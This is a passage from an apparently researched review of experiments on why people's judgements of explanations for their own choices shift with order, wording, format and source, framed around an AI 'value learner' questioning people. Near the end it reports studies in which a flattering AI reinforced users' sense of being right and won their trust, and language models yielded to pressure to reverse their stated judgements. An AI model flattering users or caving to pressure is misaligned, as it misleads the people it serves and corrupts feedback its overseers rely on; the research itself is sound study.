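The last column divides each difference by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The effect on Switch moved the average rating across the neutral point of 4. On average, people who judged Switch first rated flipping the switch as mildly good, while people who had just judged one of the other cases rated it as mildly bad.

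Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. At least a fifth of participants would therefore have answered this question differently if they had seen the cases in the other order.

Half of the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two cases the same, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also not reliably smaller among philosophers, including those who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the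 cases the same rose from 26 per cent when Switch came first to 56 per cent when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers it rose only from 42 to 52 per cent, though chance could explain the difference between these groups. The experiment was large enough to detect even a modest difference between philosophers and others, so not finding one is evidence that any such difference is small.

Philosophers disagree about what such results mean for their profession. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the usual methods of ethics, partly by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how people consider the scenarios. A seminar that compares many cases over several weeks might well produce steadier judgements than a questionnaire. However, a value learner that questions ordinary people about everyday choices will usually collect their judgements the way a questionnaire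 does.

The same participants also chose between a safe and a risky plan for dealing with a deadly disease or a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 79 per cent took the risk when the first problem gave the number of people who would die, but only 32 per cent did when it gave the number who would be saved. The second problem used the opposite description, but the first description still had some influence on both philosophers and others. Those who had started with deaths took the risk more often than people who saw the number saved first, and those who had started with the number saved took it less often than people who saw deaths first.

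### When the second verdict moves away from the first

Order affects some moral judgements more than others. Wiegmann and colleagues (2012) argued in *Order effects in moral judgment* that it affects only actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when an unacceptable one comes immediately before. The large shift in Switch fits this pattern. The smaller shifts in Push and Drop do not, because people normally judge both more harshly than Switch but judged them less harshly when Switch came first, so the pattern is a tendency with exceptions.

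*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,023 people decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In the first, participants imagined being a judge whom a hospital had asked for guidance. A patient wanted to end his life there so that his organs could save two other people. He had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. In a small pilot, 9 of 11 people approved of the request from the patient with multiple sclerosis, and 5 of 12 approved of the one from the patient with depression.

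Across the five experiments, order affected how people judged only one case in each pair. They judged the other much the same whether it came first or second. When the affected case came second, people judged it more like the first case in some pairs, as in the trolley experiments, and less like it in others. A person who has just approved a sympathetic request may see the next one as worse by comparison.

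Order effects are harder to correct when they can go in either direction. If second verdicts always moved towards first ones, the designers of a value learner could estimate the usual shift and subtract it. But a customer who has just defended paying less to a rude seller might judge paying less to a slow one more leniently, for the sake of consistency, or more harshly, by contrast. The designers would have to measure the effect separately for each pair of questions.

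### From cases to principles

After the moral dilemmas, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. The doctrine offers a reason to approve of the switch but condemn the push, because the person on the sidetrack dies as a side effect, whereas the hiker's body stops the boxcar.

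Accepting the doctrine at that point is somewhat like accepting an explanation of one's own verdicts, because the participant has just treated two cases differently and now sees a general claim that would account for the difference. But the question did not mention the participant's earlier answers, and the doctrine would justify the verdicts without explaining what caused them. Even so, if the order of the cases affects people's verdicts, it could also affect which principle they find appealing afterwards.

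Schwitzgebel and Cushman found such an effect among philosophers in their 2012 paper. All the philosophers had read the same cases before they judged the doctrine, but 62 per cent of those who saw Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. The gap was wider when the researchers also took account of the order of the moral luck cases. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to treat the cases differently, 70 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when both came in the opposite order. The gap was almost as large among specialists in ethics, at 62 per cent compared with 29 per cent. Some philosophers seem to have reached their verdicts on the cases under the influence of order and then chosen a principle to match.

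In the same experiment, philosophers' views of a principle about moral luck also depended on the order of the cases, but their views of a principle about acting and failing to act did not. The comparison group showed the reverse pattern. Order did not affect the comparison group's views of double effect, possibly because many of them never noticed the connection between the abstract question and the boxcars.

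The effect on endorsement of the doctrine also did not reappear in the larger experiment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing Push or Drop first. Given the margin of error, any gap in the original direction could have been at most 6 points, compared with 16 in the earlier study. Among non-philosophers the figures were 51 and 58 per cent, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original effect. The same pattern had appeared among non-philosophers in 2012, and the researchers could not explain it.

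The second experiment changed the original design by replacing Push with Drop for half of the participants, asking half to reflect, and putting the disaster problems between the boxcars and the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers who had not heard of the earlier research answered under conditions close to the original ones. Their support for the doctrine was 55 per cent when Switch came first and 54 per cent when Push came first, but the group was too small to rule out a 16-point effect.

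The content of the cases had a clearer influence. Participants also said whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when the harm is personal and face to face. Among philosophers, 32 per cent of those who had seen Drop said that personal harm was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen Push. The examples a machine uses to illustrate its questions could therefore affect which principles people endorse, even if it counterbalances the order of the examples perfectly.

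### Two sides of a lawsuit

In a classic 1959 experiment on persuasion, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people an edited record of a lawsuit for damages, with the plaintiff's whole case in one block and the defence's in another. They varied which block came first, whether a week passed between the two blocks, and whether a week passed between the second block and the judgement.

| Time between the two sides | Time before the judgement | Side with the advantage |
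|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The first (primacy) |
| One week | None | The last (recency) |
| One week | One week | Neither |

Miller and Campbell explained the pattern by how people forget, quickly at first and then more slowly. If people hear the second message a week after the first, they have already forgotten much of the first, so the second has the advantage when they judge right away. If they wait another week before judging, they have forgotten much of the second message too. Forgetting alone can't explain primacy, because the first message is always older. The first message must have some separate advantage, perhaps because people pay more attention to it, that shows once neither message is fresh.

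When a value learner shows both explanations on one screen and asks for an immediate verdict, the conditions resemble those in the top row of the table, which is reassuring. Other ways of asking are riskier. If an assistant suggested on Monday that a customer had punished the seller for bad manners, suggested a week later that she had been in a bad temper, and then asked which was right, the bad-temper explanation would have the advantage. If it gave both explanations in that order on Monday but waited a week to ask, the bad-manners explanation would have the advantage. The comparison is loose, however, because the customer also remembers the sale itself, not just what the assistant told her about it.

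Later research on trials has had mixed results. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reviews earlier work and reports that most studies of evidence within a trial found recency, but some found primacy and others found both. It also describes experiments in which evidence was more persuasive in chronological order than in random order. Position may therefore matter partly because it affects how easy a story is to follow. An explanation of a choice is often a story too, and "she was rude, so you became angry, so you offered less" might be less persuasive if another explanation interrupted it.

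People also show primacy when they judge things for themselves without hearing any arguments. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, asked people to taste between two and five wines one at a time and then pick the best. They found a large primacy effect. This experiment did concern people's own preferences, and the task resembles reading several explanations and then picking the best. But the tasters had to remember the earlier wines, whereas someone comparing two written explanations can reread both.

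### Knowing which side to defend

An order effect is a problem for any theory that people learn rationally. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after learning *A* and *B* is proportional to P(*H*) × P(*A* and *B* | *H*). Since "*A* and *B*" means the same as "*B* and *A*", the final belief can't depend on the order unless the order itself carries information. For example, a customer who assumes that a machine lists the most likely explanation first has a reason to favour that one.

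Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this property to look for *motivated reasoning*, which means processing information in a way that favours what one would like to believe. They gave Americans information about real ballot propositions. In the first experiment, participants learned which party's politicians tended to support a proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, the politicians' support should have more influence when people learn about it first.

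Endorsements from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but they had no more influence at the beginning than at the end. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial order effect in the expected direction. Information can evidently influence people strongly without producing an order effect.

In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, while others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against. Among those who knew from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. A smaller difference appeared when participants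 earned money for predicting how others would vote.

Little and Nunnari found that participants who knew they would argue in favour became more favourable as they read the information, which accounted for about half of the order effect. These participants did not remember helpful information significantly better, so selective memory seems to have contributed little. Little and Nunnari had not originally planned to analyse how opinions changed during reading, so this finding is more tentative than the main result.

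When a machine questions a person's choice, that person already has a side because they made the choice. If the machine asks whether they stand by it before showing any explanations, they may commit themselves and then read the explanations for ways to defend it. The moral and legal cases fit this account loosely, because participants had to answer the first case before they saw the second, but the wine tasters showed primacy without any such commitment. Asking for a verdict only after showing both explanations might reduce the effect. It might also make no difference to people who feel no need to defend a low offer for a box of chocolates. They would read the explanations more as participants did in Little and Nunnari's first experiment.

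## Do wording, format and source change which explanation people accept?

Even when designers counterbalance the order of two explanations, one may have an advantage because of how it is written or who offers it. A customer might more readily accept that her mood explains her low offer if she hears it from a sympathetic interviewer than if she reads it on a form, or if the explanation includes a sentence about the brain. These effects are hard to isolate because a clearer table or a gentler word often also changes what the reader learns. Many of the experiments asked people to judge explanations of other people's behaviour, so the results may not apply to explanations of their own.

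### Questions from an interviewer

The executives in MacCrimmon (1968), *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, were judging their own choices. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) describes the procedure. After answering a problem like Allais's, each of the 38 executives received two written answers, supposedly from people in a similar experiment. One answer followed the sure-thing principle and defended it, while the other showed the Allais pattern and argued for the value of certainty. The executive picked one in writing and gave reasons. MacCrimmon repeated this twice with small variations, then interviewed the executives to check that they had understood and to have them weigh the competing justifications.

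The written stage was fairly even-handed, since both positions had a defence that seemed to come from the executives' peers. But MacCrimmon reported a shift towards the principle at the interview stage, where he was present. As Mongin points out, participants could have heard his clarifications as arguments. An interviewer who asks "Did you notice that most of the tickets pay the same in both options?" expresses no opinion but draws attention to the feature that Savage's argument relies on. Asking "Did you notice that you would be giving up a guaranteed million?" is just as factual but favours Allais.

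We can't tell from the interviews alone how much of the shift came from pressure and how much from better understanding. A comparison with an interviewer who sympathised with Allais would have helped. According to *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), later data made MacCrimmon himself less confident and led him to suggest re-evaluating the theory.

Moskowitz's 1974 experiment replaced MacCrimmon's interview with a free discussion among the participants. The shift towards the principle was only slight, roughly as one would expect if MacCrimmon's presence had added to the pressure. But Moskowitz changed other features too, and a group can also exert pressure. A participant who hears three others call the pattern a mistake may give in without being convinced.

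In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson left out the discussion. They had 19 people make choices and then rate a long list of general rules from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Some of the rules came from expected utility theory, and one recommended preferring certainty in some circumstances. Participants rated the certainty rule higher on average than the theory's rules. But average ratings were generally above 5 even for rules that conflict with each other, which Mongin takes as a sign that participants were inclined to accept whatever they read. Ten people made choices entirely consistent with the theory in the problems most like Allais's, and even they rated its rules lower on average than the certainty rule.

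A machine that showed customers one explanation at a time and asked whether they agreed could have the same problem. Many would agree with both the manners account and the mood account, some perhaps out of habit and others because they sincerely thought both had played a part. Making them pick one would give a clearer answer but would hide the difference between these two groups.

### Tables, trees and buttons

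Moskowitz also presented the same gambles in words, as matrices and as branching trees, to make the sure-thing principle as clear as possible. Slovic and colleagues report that participants still rejected it. Other researchers have found that the format makes a considerable difference, though it seldom eliminates all violations of the principle.

Keller (1985), in *The Effects of Problem Representation on the Sure-Thing and Substitution Principles*, compared written problems with two visual displays, a matrix whose column widths were proportional to the events' probabilities and a set of tubes containing 100 labelled balls. People broke the sure-thing principle less often with the matrices than with the written problems or the tubes, and less often still after learning to draw the matrices themselves from a written problem. The training may have helped them understand the problem, but it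 may also have suggested that the matrix was the right way to think about it.

Savage's ticket table has a similar effect. In an experiment by Incekara-Hafalir and Stecher, cited in *Allais from Experience* (Harman and Gonzalez, 2015), the table reduced the share of people with inconsistent answers from 60 to 40 per cent. Harman and Gonzalez had 100 people recruited online answer Allais's problems in several formats. With the usual written descriptions, 58 per cent took the safe option when it was certain, but only 11 per cent took it in the long-shot problem, so at least 47 per cent must have shown the Allais pattern. The table reduced the number of inconsistent answers here too.

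In their most unusual format, participants saw two blank buttons instead of written descriptions. Each button paid out at random according to one of the gambles, and participants made 100 presses, choosing either button each time. The Allais pattern disappeared from the group results, but individual participants were inconsistent about as often as with written descriptions. Their inconsistencies must therefore have gone in both directions and cancelled out.

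The buttons gave people different information as well as a different format. The risky gamble in the certain-million problem (played here for 1,000 and 5,000 points) has a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing on each draw. Someone who presses its button 50 times has a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing that result. People who never see it have no reason to fear losing a sure gain, because as far as they know the button always pays.

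Splitting an outcome in two comes closer to keeping the content constant. A screen can show the sure million as "a 100 per cent chance of $1 million" or "an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million". The two descriptions are mathematically identical, but Weber found that splitting outcomes like this eliminated the Allais pattern. This may help explain why the Osnabrück participants, who saw strips of tickets from the start, initially broke the principle about equally often in each direction.

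Defenders of Savage can say that the split version removes a confusion and lets people see what they are choosing, while defenders of Allais can reply that it hides the certainty that people cared about. The data fit both readings because the experiments recorded only what people chose in each format. Nobody asked participants to compare both versions and say which represented the choice properly, as Benjamin and colleagues did with their Cornell students. The participants didn't judge explanations either. If a table makes people more likely to follow the principle, it probably also makes them more likely to accept "you overlooked the tickets that don't matter" as an account of why they broke it, but that is an extrapolation.

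### Calling an influence a bias

Labels may matter more when an explanation is unflattering. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed eight well-known biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.3 and the average American 6.8. When another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was smaller but remained. This tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself is called the *bias blind spot*. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* reports that Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the 2002 effects in 2021, in experiments whose plans they had registered in advance.

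The next experiment is closer to a value learner's question because participants judged whether a bias had affected something they had just done. Pronin and colleagues had 91 students rate themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and said how their ratings would compare with the most objective measures available. Only 24 per cent of the 79 said their ratings were too generous, while 63 per cent said they were accurate and 13 per cent said they were too modest.

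Some of those who defended their ratings were presumably right. If the 91 students were typical of Stanford and about half of them really were better than average, then roughly 34 of the 79 had overrated their standing, but only 19 admitted it. So a good number of people rejected a true explanation of their own answers, but fewer than the 76 per cent who denied any bias in their favour.

Pronin and colleagues mostly avoided the word "bias". Their first surveys called each bias an "effect" or a "tendency", and the students who rated themselves read about a "better than average" effect. People resisted even these mild descriptions, so the word "bias" alone probably doesn't explain their resistance. Since everyone in each study read the same wording, we can't tell from the results whether a harsher word would have increased the resistance.

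A third experiment offers a weak comparison. Pairs of students took a test of "social intelligence", and the experimenter gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one, regardless of how they had done. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. The students then read about the tendency to favour tests on which one does well, and answered two questions about their own opinion of the test and their partner's. These are the average answers from the 15 pairs, on a scale from 1 to 7:

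| Question about the opinion of the test | Partner | Self |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the score influence it? | 4.30 | 3.57 |
| How much does it reflect a "self-protective" tendency? | 4.07 | 3.67 |

The students saw more influence on their partner than on themselves, but the gap was smaller for the question that named the tendency, and could there be due to chance. They admitted to being self-protective about as much as they admitted to being influenced. If an unflattering name made people defensive, one would expect a lower figure for themselves in the second row. The questions always came in the same order and had different content, however, so this is only a hint that labels may matter less than one might think. (It made no significant difference whether students judged themselves or their partner first.)

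There are still good reasons to expect the word "bias" to lower acceptance. Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 airport travellers and found that the worse a bias made a person look, the more immune to it people claimed to be, with a correlation of 0.70 across 16 biases. But the unflattering biases also tended to be ones people rarely notice in themselves, so the two influences are hard to separate. Procrastination is unflattering, but people know when they are doing it, and students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates.

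Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes the blind spot to two causes besides the wish to think well of oneself. People check themselves for bias by introspection, which usually can't detect it, and they believe they see the world as it is. A customer who hears that a bias lowered her offer may therefore search her memory, find only a rude seller and her own reasonable response, and conclude that the explanation is wrong, even though she would find the same things if it were right.

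The word "bias" also combines two questions that a value learner needs to separate. A customer who rejects "your temper lowered your offer, which was a bias" may mean that their temper didn't affect the offer, or that it did but the lower offer was justified.

### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People more readily accept explanations of themselves that are vague and pleasant. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same description, which each student believed was written for them individually. Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. The statements included remarks about wanting to be liked and being self-critical. The students rated the description's accuracy at 4.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists call this the *Forer effect*,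 or the Barnum effect after the showman P. T. Barnum.

The students were judging themselves, and the content was the same for everyone. Their high ratings had some basis, because most people do want to be liked, but they were mistaken to conclude that the test had discovered something about them in particular. This error is milder than defending a choice one never made, as people sometimes do after false feedback, but it still matters for competing explanations. "You wanted to be fair, though you also like a good deal" could satisfy both the customers who offered the rude seller less and those who paid her full price, so it doesn't explain why a customer made one choice rather than the other.

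In 1974 the psychologist C. R. Snyder tested whether apparent precision strengthens the effect. He gave people the same horoscope, word for word, but told them different things about its origin. They found it most accurate when they believed he had based it on the year, month and day of their birth, less accurate when they believed he had used only the year and month, and least accurate when he described it as true of people in general.

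Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the research in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and found that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones, though an unfavourable description becomes more acceptable when it comes from someone of high status. They also found that people can generally tell a statement that is true of them from one that is true of them and few others. The questions "Is this accurate?" and "Is this more true of you than of most people?" may therefore get quite different answers about the same explanation.

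The manners account of the low offer is more flattering to the customer than the mood account, because acting on a principle is more admirable than losing her temper. Some of its support would probably come from that difference alone. Designers could try to make the two accounts equally pleasant, but they couldn't remove the flattery entirely without changing the explanations themselves.

### Adding the brain

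An explanation can also gain credibility by sounding scientific. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of well-established psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one was circular, amounting to little more than the claim that people misjudge what others know. Some versions of each also attributed the finding to brain circuits, which added nothing to the logic. Mentioning brain circuits made the bad explanations more satisfying to people without neuroscience training and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts.

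Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested whether neuroscience impresses people only because it makes explanations longer. Among 322 participants, longer explanations were more satisfying, and neuroscience made explanations more satisfying regardless of length. The researchers then asked 255 people to choose between a good and a bad explanation of the same finding. People usually picked the good one, but that advantage disappeared when only the bad one included irrelevant neuroscience. Of the neuroscience experiments, this one comes closest to comparing rival explanations directly.

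Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found much the same with different materials in four experiments with 385 students, reported in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, and raised them more than irrelevant material from the social sciences or other natural sciences did. Pictures of brain scans had no further effect. In a separate series of ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, such pictures made little or no difference, which casts doubt on an earlier claim that they are persuasive by themselves.

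All of these participants judged explanations of how people in general behave. A customer has some evidence about her own offer that she lacks about a laboratory finding, and this could protect her from being swayed by an irrelevant remark about brain circuits. It might not, since she can't observe her brain circuits or check the remark against her memory. The content was also not strictly constant, because a sentence about the brain is irrelevant only to someone who knows enough to see that it explains nothing. A layperson may reasonably take it as a sign that scientists have found the cause.

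### When a machine writes the explanation

A value learner would usually write the explanations itself, and people may react to that fact as well as to the text. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received replies written by an AI. Some were told that an AI had written the reply, while others were led to believe that a person had. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. Only the label differed systematically, so the difference in ratings was an effect of the perceived source. This effect may not extend to explanations of choices, because people may doubt that a machine cares about them and still trust its analysis.

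Some people seem ready to trust what AI tells them about themselves. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 238 people fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. Those who believed the predictions from one source tended to believe the others too. People with a more positive attitude to AI rated its predictions as more valid and more personal. No AI had analysed anyone, so they were not responding to any special insight in the predictions.

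Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on the effects of flattering AI, with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who dealt with a flattering AI became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those whose AI was less agreeable. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

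Of all these experiments, this one most resembles an AI asking people whether they stand by what they did. It is also among the least controlled tests of presentation, because the flattering AI differed from the other in what it endorsed as well as in its tone. Participants' higher ratings of the flattering AI therefore don't show that it gave them a truer account of the conflict, since an AI that told everyone they were right would have pleased both sides of the same quarrel.

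## Why are these verdicts so easily moved?

People often can't observe what caused their choices, so they can't check each explanation against the real reason. This leaves room for the order of the explanations, or a remark about brain circuits, to sway them. The reasons they recall first can crowd out others, they revise their opinions one item at a time, and the answer they begin to favour affects how they read the next argument. These effects can occur together, though they sometimes push in opposite directions. The experiments behind these findings mostly used stockings, photographs, apartments and lawsuits, and none gave people competing explanations of an ambiguous choice.

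### Causes people can't observe

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe what looked like a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position had an effect, but suggested that shoppers may be in the habit of looking at everything before choosing.

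These people rejected an explanation for their own choices that was true of the group. Some of them may have been right, because about a quarter would have picked the right-most pair even if position had no effect, but they can't all have been right.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly cause a response like theirs, not by observing their own thinking. If so, people should also accept false explanations that sound plausible. In one experiment, some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. In another, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a graphic description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet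 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so both groups were probably relying on the same theory about what moves readers.

An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier comes closer to a choice between competing explanations. People had to tie together two hanging cords too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and most then found the solution within 45 seconds. Some of them had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless. All of these people said that the twirled weight had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

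Despite the bias blind spot, people sometimes accept explanations that make their judgement look unreliable, even when those explanations are false. In the power saw study, more than half of the students reported an influence that did not exist. Noise is an obvious and blameless distraction. A customer could likewise accept that a bad mood explained her low offer because everyone knows that bad moods make people stingy, even if hers had no effect on the price. A value learner would then record a bias that never occurred.

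This does not necessarily mean that people know nothing about their choices. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in daily life. Their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports, and most of the influences they expected to matter did not. They also accepted that people are often right, namely when the real cause is obvious. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics misread the stocking study because they misidentify what introspection is about. A shopper might know that the last pair felt smoothest to her without knowing why. Her answer would then be an honest report of her experience but poor evidence of what caused it.

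### Defending a choice one never made

People can fluently explain a choice they did not make. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants usually failed to notice the swap, a failure the researchers call *choice blindness*, and explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected. Some cited details that only this face had, such as its earrings. Their explanations of swapped choices differed very little from their explanations of real ones.

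They found the same thing at a supermarket, where customers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and then sampled it again before giving their reasons. The jars had a hidden second compartment, so the second sample could come from the other product. Customers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced spicy cinnamon-apple, they noticed less than half of the time.

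Choice blindness occurs with moral opinions as well as with preferences between jams, which may be too weak to be worth remembering. In a 2012 experiment, people rated their agreement with statements such as one condemning any action that might harm the innocent. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to reverse the wording, so that someone who had agreed with the condemnation appeared to have agreed that such actions are permissible. Many participants missed the change and argued coherently for the opposite of their own position.

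Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, reversed the trick by disguising people's own arguments as someone else's. In the first experiment, 237 people answered five logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the answer and argument were actually their own, and the screen credited them with an answer they had not given. When the researchers later explained the trick, about half of the participants said they had noticed it. Of the 108 who had not noticed and whose responses were usable, 56 per cent rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. The figure was 58 per cent in a second experiment with 174 people.

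In the first experiment, participants rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41 per cent of those for right ones. People seem to examine an argument more carefully when it comes from someone else and contradicts what they believe they think. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it can't show which matters more. A customer may accept her own explanation that she was in a temper with little scrutiny, but examine the same words closely if a machine suggests them. That scrutiny might not make her verdict more accurate, though, because a careful reader can find the right answer to a logic problem, but the question of why she made her offer may have no such answer.

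AI companies rely on a similar kind of judgement when they train models on people's choices between two answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested 50 people recruited online. They read pairs of AI answers, chose the better one in each pair, and then justified their choice on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. Participants noticed 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the name Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. The swapped answer said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

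Poor memory probably explains much of this, because the participants could not see both answers while writing their justifications and had little reason to care which was better. But some remembered more than they reported. In some undetected swaps, the justification fitted the answer the participant had actually chosen, and 40 per cent of participants showed some sign of awareness during the experiment or afterwards.

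Wu also tried a verbal version of the swap on fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025. After a model had compared two answers and given its reasons, Wu calmly attributed the opposite choice to it and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, while the other six did so in 4 to 33 per cent. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, although six models still detected nearly every false attribution. Most models were much less steady when Wu described their choices correctly but openly pressed them to change their choices. The median rate of giving in was 91 per cent. Verdicts would therefore still be unstable if models of this kind replaced human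 judges.

### False feedback and later preferences

A false report of someone's choice would do less harm if they returned to their original view at the next opportunity. Psychologists have had evidence since the 1950s that choices influence what people want afterwards. In the standard experiment, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good, and ease the discomfort by deciding it was less good than they had thought.

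Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same result would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose everyone in a group rates two posters 6 out of 10, but the ratings are imprecise. Half the group likes the first poster two points more than the second, and the other half likes the second two points more. Each person chooses the poster they prefer. If they then rate both posters again, the chosen one will come out ahead by about two points on average. That gap reflects a preference they had before choosing, which the first ratings missed.

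Chen and Risen proved that this happens whenever ratings measure preferences imperfectly and choices partly follow preferences. They also tested the idea by having some people rate paintings twice before choosing between two of them. The second rating was higher than the first for the painting they later chose and lower for the one they later rejected. The choice could not have caused these changes because it came afterwards.

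One way to answer the objection is for the experimenter to determine what the participant appears to have chosen. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes a study in which people pressed a key to choose between two hidden holiday destinations and only then learned which one they had picked. Their choices could not reveal any preference, but their later ratings still moved in favour of the destination they had supposedly chosen.

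Choice blindness provides another answer. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces and swapped the chosen photograph in three of the six pairs they analysed. Participants explained each of these choices and rated both faces. They later chose from every pair again, without any swaps, and then rated all the faces one by one. They detected no more than a third of the swaps, even counting suspicions they raised only at the end.

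People picked the same face again 93.3 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6 per cent of the time after a swap. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this gap. If the first choice merely revealed a preference, people should have gone back to the face they first picked, but the swap led many of them to choose the other one. People returned to their original choice only 43.8 per cent of the time after swaps they hadn't detected, compared with 82.5 per cent after swaps they had. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because people with strong preferences may notice more swaps and also change their minds less.

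The final ratings are evidence that participants did more than repeat a remembered answer, since they no longer saw the faces in pairs. On a ten-point scale, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points above the rejected one if there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points above it after a swap. Most of the change came from higher ratings for the rejected face.

Preferences that people already hold can shift too. Hornsby and Love had people choose between two electoral candidates on trivial grounds, such as a fondness for cats over dogs. When the chosen candidate later revealed a political belief, people tended to agree with it more, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing.

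All of this feedback was about what people had chosen, but a false explanation of why they chose it might have a similar effect. If a customer accepts a machine's explanation that she offered less because she didn't want to reward rudeness, she may become less willing to reward it in future. Her later choices would then fit the explanation even if it was wrong about her original offer.

### The reasons that come to mind first

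People also differ in which of their own reasons they remember at the moment of judging. *Aspects of Endowment* (Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, 2007) studied this with the *endowment effect*, in which people who own something put a higher price on it than people who don't. In the typical experiment, some participants receive a coffee mug and state the lowest price they would sell it for. Others receive no mug and state the smallest amount of money they would choose over one. Both groups are choosing between a mug and money, but sellers typically ask for about twice as much. Psychologists usually attribute this to people being more sensitive to losses than to gains.

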